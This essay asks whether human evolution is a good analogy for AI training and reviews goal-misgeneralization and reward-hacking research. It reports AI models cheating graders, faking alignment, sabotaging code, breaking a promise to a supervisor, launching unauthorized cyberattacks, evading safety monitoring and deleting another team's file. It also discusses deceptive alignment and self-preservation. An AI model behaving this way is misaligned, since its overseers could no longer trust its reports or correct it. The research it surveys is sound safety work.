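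Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, treats human evolution as an encouraging example of alignment. He estimates that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by a factor of more than 10,000. He thinks what matters is how fit people are, whether or not they consciously pursue fitness. In his view, a real failure would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. If such failures were common, he says, archaeologists should have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants.

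Katja Grace reaches a similar view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), where she writes that humans seem "weirdly aligned with natural selection".

Cannell's critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose animals that reproduce asexually have 1.1 surviving young each, and a new gene gives its carriers 10% more than animals without it. As the gene spreads, it also harms every animal, so the average for those without it falls steadily from 1.1 to 0.7. Carriers keep their 10% advantage throughout, so the gene takes over. By then each animal has 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 young, and the population is shrinking by 23% a generation. Selection can therefore promote a gene that drives its species towards extinction, and a large population doesn't prove that its members do what selection favours.

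The critics are right about selection, but Cannell can still say that humans have done well on almost any reasonable measure. The two sides are partly answering different questions. People plainly don't aim to spread their genes, as the critics say, but their other aims have been compatible with enormous population growth, as Cannell says. That compatibility also matters to someone worried about AI, because people could live well alongside a system whose goals differed somewhat from theirs.

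But Cannell's evidence for this is thin. The absence of ruined elephant cities is reassuring only if elephants, or some other species, had a chance to build them. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species to have developed advanced technology, so he has only one case, and it is still in progress. Most of the growth he cites also came before reliable contraception was common, and fertility has since fallen below replacement in many countries.

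Whether the trial has gone well also depends on what the designer wanted. Byrnes asks how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with another molecule that didn't lead to cancer. She might be pleased if she only wanted them to pass on some kind of hereditary information, or horrified if she wanted them to pass on DNA. In either case, she would have designed the same people 100,000 years ago.

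### How much a single case can add

Even people who accept the strong argument may doubt that the human case adds much to it. The maze example already shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with several goals. Anyone who understands this should expect some trained systems to behave unexpectedly in new conditions, even without an example from biology.

The value of the example depends on how surprising it is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually produces badly mistaken goals and that it seldom does. Because evolution is so different from training, she would expect humans to have goals other than fitness in either case, with a probability of 90% if the first view is right and 80% if the second is. Learning that humans do have other goals should raise her confidence in the first view only from 50% to

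0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The human case should have much more effect on someone who believed that a selected system always adopts its selection criterion as its goal, because a single exception refutes that belief. It is therefore good evidence that a selected system can end up with a different goal, but weak evidence about how often AI training will go wrong.

Some human motives have also carried over well to modern conditions, which favours the optimists. Parents in tower blocks love their children, though humans did not evolve in such buildings. Most people are still very reluctant to kill, although they may be less so when firing a missile at someone far away. A fair argument from human evolution would count these motives along with those that haven't carried over well.

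A reader commenting on Soares's essay observes that any solution to the alignment problem will have to exploit some difference between AI development and evolution. The fact that humans diverged from fitness therefore can't show that a particular proposal will fail. Critics of a proposal have to explain why the difference it relies on won't help.

### Developers who can inspect, test and retrain

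Perhaps the most important difference is that natural selection has no foresight, while developers know what they want. They can examine a network's internal workings, test it in invented situations, and retrain it if they dislike the results. Soares concedes that people who foresee the difficulties have a better chance than natural selection did.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that selection couldn't have directed human motives at inclusive fitness, because until recently people had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean from human writing, long before developers finish training them. This gives training a concept to work with, though Carlsmith acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee a model will care about being honest.

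Carlsmith also questions whether an AI system needs exactly the right goals. A system with complete control over the future might ruin it through a small error in its values. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power, and he thinks such systems could tolerate more mistakes. Image classifiers, for instance, make some errors that no human would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI system smarter than people.

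Testing is less reliable when a system can keep learning afterwards. Byrnes says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can even observe his own mind, but is still radically uncertain about what humanity will do. He expects more from supervising a system while it works. If people check each discovery and say what they want done with it, the system never gets as far from its makers as humans got from Ev. But he doubts that this will last, and is pessimistic overall.

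Byrnes also sets out the opposing view, held by Pope and Beren Millidge, that alignment will carry over further than abilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI system could learn such preferences before it had the skill to act on or against them. Whether this is enough depends on what the system has learned to care about. A system that wants to respect people's preferences can apply that wish to new inventions, while one that only wants approval may look for a way to get it without respecting those preferences.

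An AI system might also fake the goal its developers are testing for, whereas a squirrel can't find out what selection favours and pretend to have it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a system understands its selection criterion and does well on it in training only as a means to some other goal. Such a system might behave well until it judged that training was over. The ability to test and retrain is a great advantage over evolution, but its value depends on whether developers can tell if a system has the intended goal or is only pretending to.

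### Whether AI systems will evolve

These arguments use evolution as a comparison for training. AI systems might also undergo natural selection themselves, if some of them spread more successfully than others. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it strange that the debate about catastrophic risk has paid so little attention to natural selection. It says most commentators rely on "instrumental convergence", which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The idea is that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself, because it needs to exist to achieve almost any goal.

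The charge that evolution has been neglected is unfair if it includes arguments by analogy, since Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics have argued about evolution for years. The charge is stronger when applied to selection among AI systems, which could favour self-preservation even in systems that never reasoned about it, as natural selection did in bacteria.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry argues that today's training differs from natural selection. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for those markings become more common when the markings fool birds. Boudry says that the future spread of a language model in use doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that selection in machine learning operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems.

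Boudry's argument is convincing for a model that gives one misleading answer, since the answer won't produce more copies of that model. It is less convincing over several years, because companies keep popular models running, retire unpopular ones, and use what they learn to train the next ones. If users grow attached to a model that flatters them, its successors may flatter them too. Customers and companies would then be selecting models much as breeders selected dogs, and they might not notice every trait they were selecting for.

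## Experiments on the goals that trained AI systems acquire

Researchers can train the same kind of network many times, change the training slightly each time, and test the resulting networks in situations that the training never included. Such experiments, which cannot be done on human evolution, let them check whether machines repeat the human pattern, in which a process that selects for one thing produces a desire for another.

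### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. Training lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 levels, but in every level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

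The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. If the agent had missed the coin because it fell into the first pit, that would have been a failure of ability instead.

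An agent that runs through a level often touches the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and not get stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead used an invisible coin for comparison. Their agents missed the real coin less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

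In training, running right had always led to both the wall and the coin. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just running right, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The system also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and helps train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The acting part had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

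It may seem generous to credit such a program with a goal. Langosco and colleagues use a definition that depends only on behaviour. They ask how probable the agent's path τ would be if it came from something maximizing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and how probable it would be if it came from a device with a fixed response to each observation. A system misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

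p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The researchers checked this definition on paths they had constructed in a small grid. A path that led directly to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered after an unfamiliar start had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The definition also covers only one meaning of "goal", the outcome that behaviour tends to bring about. It doesn't require the network to represent the end of the level or search for ways to get there, and the researchers don't claim that the network did so.

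### Keys and chests

Another of their games is closer to the human case. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent needed only half the keys, but it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which showed what it already had.

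A taste for sugar works in much the same way, and Langosco and colleagues themselves compare training with evolution. They suggest that training tends to produce substitute goals that are simpler than the real objective or are met more often, just as people eat more often than they have children.

### How much variety in training helps

In the coin experiment, agents became much better at pursuing the coin in the test when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more random levels helped further. An agent that ignored the coin could miss its reward in the levels with random placement. Rohin Shah and his colleagues got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Agents trained this way could find it anywhere in a level.

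A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Developers also have to anticipate which features to vary in training. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers had wanted it to seek lines.

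Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve this kind of ambiguity after training. Their company's proprietary method compared images from training with images from 50 new levels in which the agent received no reward. It produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method is promising, but it needs someone to notice that conditions have changed, and this test involved only one simple game.

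### When the scorer can be fooled

The coin game rewarded exactly what its designers wanted, but the automated graders that developers often use to train language models by reinforcement learning can make mistakes. One such grader is a program that tests the code a model has written. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a grader's mistake instead of doing the job.

A model trained to write code could learn to aim for working programs, as its developers wanted. It could instead aim for something that usually accompanied a high score in training, such as code that looks thorough. Or it could aim for the selection criterion itself, the score, by doing whatever it expects the grader to reward.

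Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training environments where cheating was possible. In November 2025, they reported that the model learned to cheat, as they expected, but also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims, and attempt sabotage, including of the code for the study itself. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

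Training did not reward sabotage, so pursuit of a high score explains it poorly. More likely, training strengthened some broader disposition associated with cheating. One remedy, "inoculation prompting", supports this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because cheating with permission no longer involved defying its developers. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied also helped.

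### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues its score and a model that does what its developers want will behave differently only when the grader and the developers want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the simplest version of the measure is

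R(grader prefers single, leaders prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, leaders prefer single)

If the first copy used single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to describe both preferences, because if they described only the grader's, the model might act as if everyone else shared it. The team put the preferences in documents rather than in the model's instructions because a capable model might have detected a test and changed its behaviour.

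They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader. This increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. The team considered other explanations, including that later versions absorb documents better, and concluded that none could account for the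 trend.

The effect was larger when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. After reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

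Before it read any of the documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Its behaviour changed mainly when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. This is encouraging if graders always reward honesty, but it suggests that the model would be much less honest under a grader that didn't.

Training on reward hacking made models side with the grader more, though by very different amounts. In one coding test, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

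Varying the training environment, which worked for the coin, may fail here. Putting coins in new places penalizes an agent that always runs to the right, but a model that correctly predicts what each grader wants will score well however varied the training is. Højmark and colleagues also regard inoculation prompting as only a partial solution, and cite evidence that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new conditions. Their method cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

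In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, researchers trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. These results suggest that a model can do serious harm for the sake of a score without having a long-term plan.

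### Cheating by current models

Similar behaviour has occurred outside studies designed to produce it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. METR found that the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. This fits pursuit of the criterion better than a wish to solve the problems. But METR inferred this motive from what the agents wrote. Readers also pointed out in an online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, that the investigators could not question the main model and relied on other OpenAI models to help read the transcripts.

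In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range suggests that training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating, though it doesn't show what the more successful developers did differently.

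The rates also combine different kinds of failure. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using. That agent may have been pursuing free space, a correlate of what the user wanted, rather than a high score. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model has the goals its developers intended, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to get a good score.

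Whether an AI agent cheats depends on its situation as well as the model it is based on. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model's cheating rate in one set of tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will cheat when the agents around it behave differently.

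### Where people fit

People resemble the agent that collected too many keys, because they want things like food, sex and status, which used to go with reproductive success. A person who pursued reproductive success itself would behave like the imaginary man who competes to donate to sperm banks. The late version of o3 was more like him than like most people, because it changed its behaviour when it learned that the grader would reward something different.

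Unlike human ancestors, language models can learn what they are being selected for, and tracking what the grader rewards improves a model's score in almost every training environment. This is a reason for caution about predicting AI goals from human ones. Someone who reasoned only from the human case might expect a trained model to acquire a goal comparable to the human taste for sugar, and overlook the possibility that it would pursue the score itself.

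The human case provides no evidence about how often training produces what designers want, because natural selection had no designer. The coin experiments show that training can produce what designers want in a simple game, where researchers can move the coin and see where the agent goes. The corresponding test is harder for language models, because researchers have to change what a model expects its grader to reward without the model recognizing the test.
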